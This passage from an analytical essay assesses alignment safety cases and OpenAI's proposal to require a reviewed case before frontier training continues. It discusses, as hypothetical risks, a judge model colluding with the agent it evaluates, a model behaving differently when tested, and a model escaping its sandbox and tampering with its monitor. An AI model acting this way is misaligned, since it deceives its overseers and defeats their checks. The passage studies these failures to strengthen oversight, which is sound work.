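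Dependence is also a worse problem here than in ordinary engineering, because a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested. A kernel fault can defeat two safety properties at once, but the fault does not depend on whether anyone is testing the kernel. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that, in the debate argument, the model that simulates human judges could also misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. The oracle and the system under test would then share a cause of failure even if different teams had built them. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but leave open whether that would work for very capable judges.

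OpenAI's use of several layers of protection raises the same question. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, these layers reduce dependence on any single safeguard, and the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Using different kinds of layers makes sense because a network barrier still works when a model's chain of thought becomes unreadable. But if a single ability, such as finding unknown security flaws, lets a model both leave its sandbox and tamper with its monitor, multiplying the layers' failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

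Much of the evidence also comes from weaker models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it sought "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence carries over only if the larger run doesn't produce behaviour that the smaller ones lacked. An assessor should record this assumption as a sideclaim and look for reasons to doubt it. One reason is that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than the model it was due to replace.

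Experiments on debate have a similar limit. Buhl and colleagues cite studies in which debate helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Debate had not so far shown this benefit when the debaters had little or no extra information. A judge of a superhuman research agent would face a gap in ability, which may be a different problem from a gap in information.

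Finally, assessors have not examined the two arguments equally closely. Buhl and colleagues published their doubts about their own argument. Apollo is assigning six people for four months to check OpenAI's four claims, with access to unreleased models and training data. It plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The review may well add to the known doubts about OpenAI's argument without making the argument any weaker.

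Gohar and colleagues want a record of how each doubt was found. Such a record would help here because it would show whether the search was systematic or opportunistic.

### Using the methods without publishing a score

These difficulties reduce the value of the figures more than the value of the exercise. Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques", but writing it led them to research questions that became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Clymer likewise expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Most of that clarity comes from the premises and defeaters. Rough probabilities then help show whether a proposed study would remove a shared cause or only strengthen support that is already adequate.

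A published score would be much harder to defend. In the invented example, "Approach B: 84%" is correct only if the supports are independent, and a reader cannot see that condition from the score alone. Developers would also have a reason to compete for the highest score. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety can encourage motivated reasoning. Competition would make this worse, because the developers would choose both the probabilities and the rule for combining them.

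OpenAI has already had a milder version of this problem when measuring capability. In late 2026 it proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders could not verify the values that OpenAI published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The problem is worse for confidence scores for alignment arguments because they also depend on somebody's opinion of every premise, whereas perplexity is calculated from text with a formula.

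Instead of a single number, a developer could publish the premises, the open defeaters, the range of results under different assumptions about dependence, and the shared cause that would change the decision. This is less convenient, but a regulator comparing A with B would know to investigate whether the probability of the shared cause is above or below one in three.

### OpenAI's proposal to require a case before training continues

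On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, though that is a distant goal. OpenAI also expects it to be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

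The timing partly answers an objection from Feakins and colleagues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have finished it, whereas engineers in established industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A case that developers must have before training continues can still change what they build. However, OpenAI's guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

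The fullest press account, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how people would review a case:

- Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives its own assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
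- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

The dissent report is close to a search for defeaters, and the training team must respond to the doubts it raises, even inconvenient ones. The rule about new problems treats a case much as Assurance 2.0 treats a claim with an unanswered defeater, but it is stricter in practice because training stops while people investigate.

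The accounts by 卜, The Indian Express and thezvi describe no method for judging confidence, such as a scale, a required probability or a rule for combining doubts. They do mention thresholds for some of the evidence, such as how often a model recognises a test. Confidence in the argument as a whole seems to be left to the leaders who hold the vetoes.

This choice is defensible because no one can estimate these premises well, but the vetoes also have a shared cause of failure. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all read the same safety case and it leaves out the flaw, they will probably all miss it. The dissent report therefore matters more than a fourth veto would, provided its author has evidence the training team did not select.

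The guidelines also include a heading on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. thezvi doubts that listing risks one by one is adequate, and thinks even the full set of measures would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would improve the argument from training and tests, because a blocked attempt contradicts the premise that there were no attempts.

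By November 2026, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to InfoCom, its later proposal on capability limits would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which it has found harder to maintain as models become more capable.
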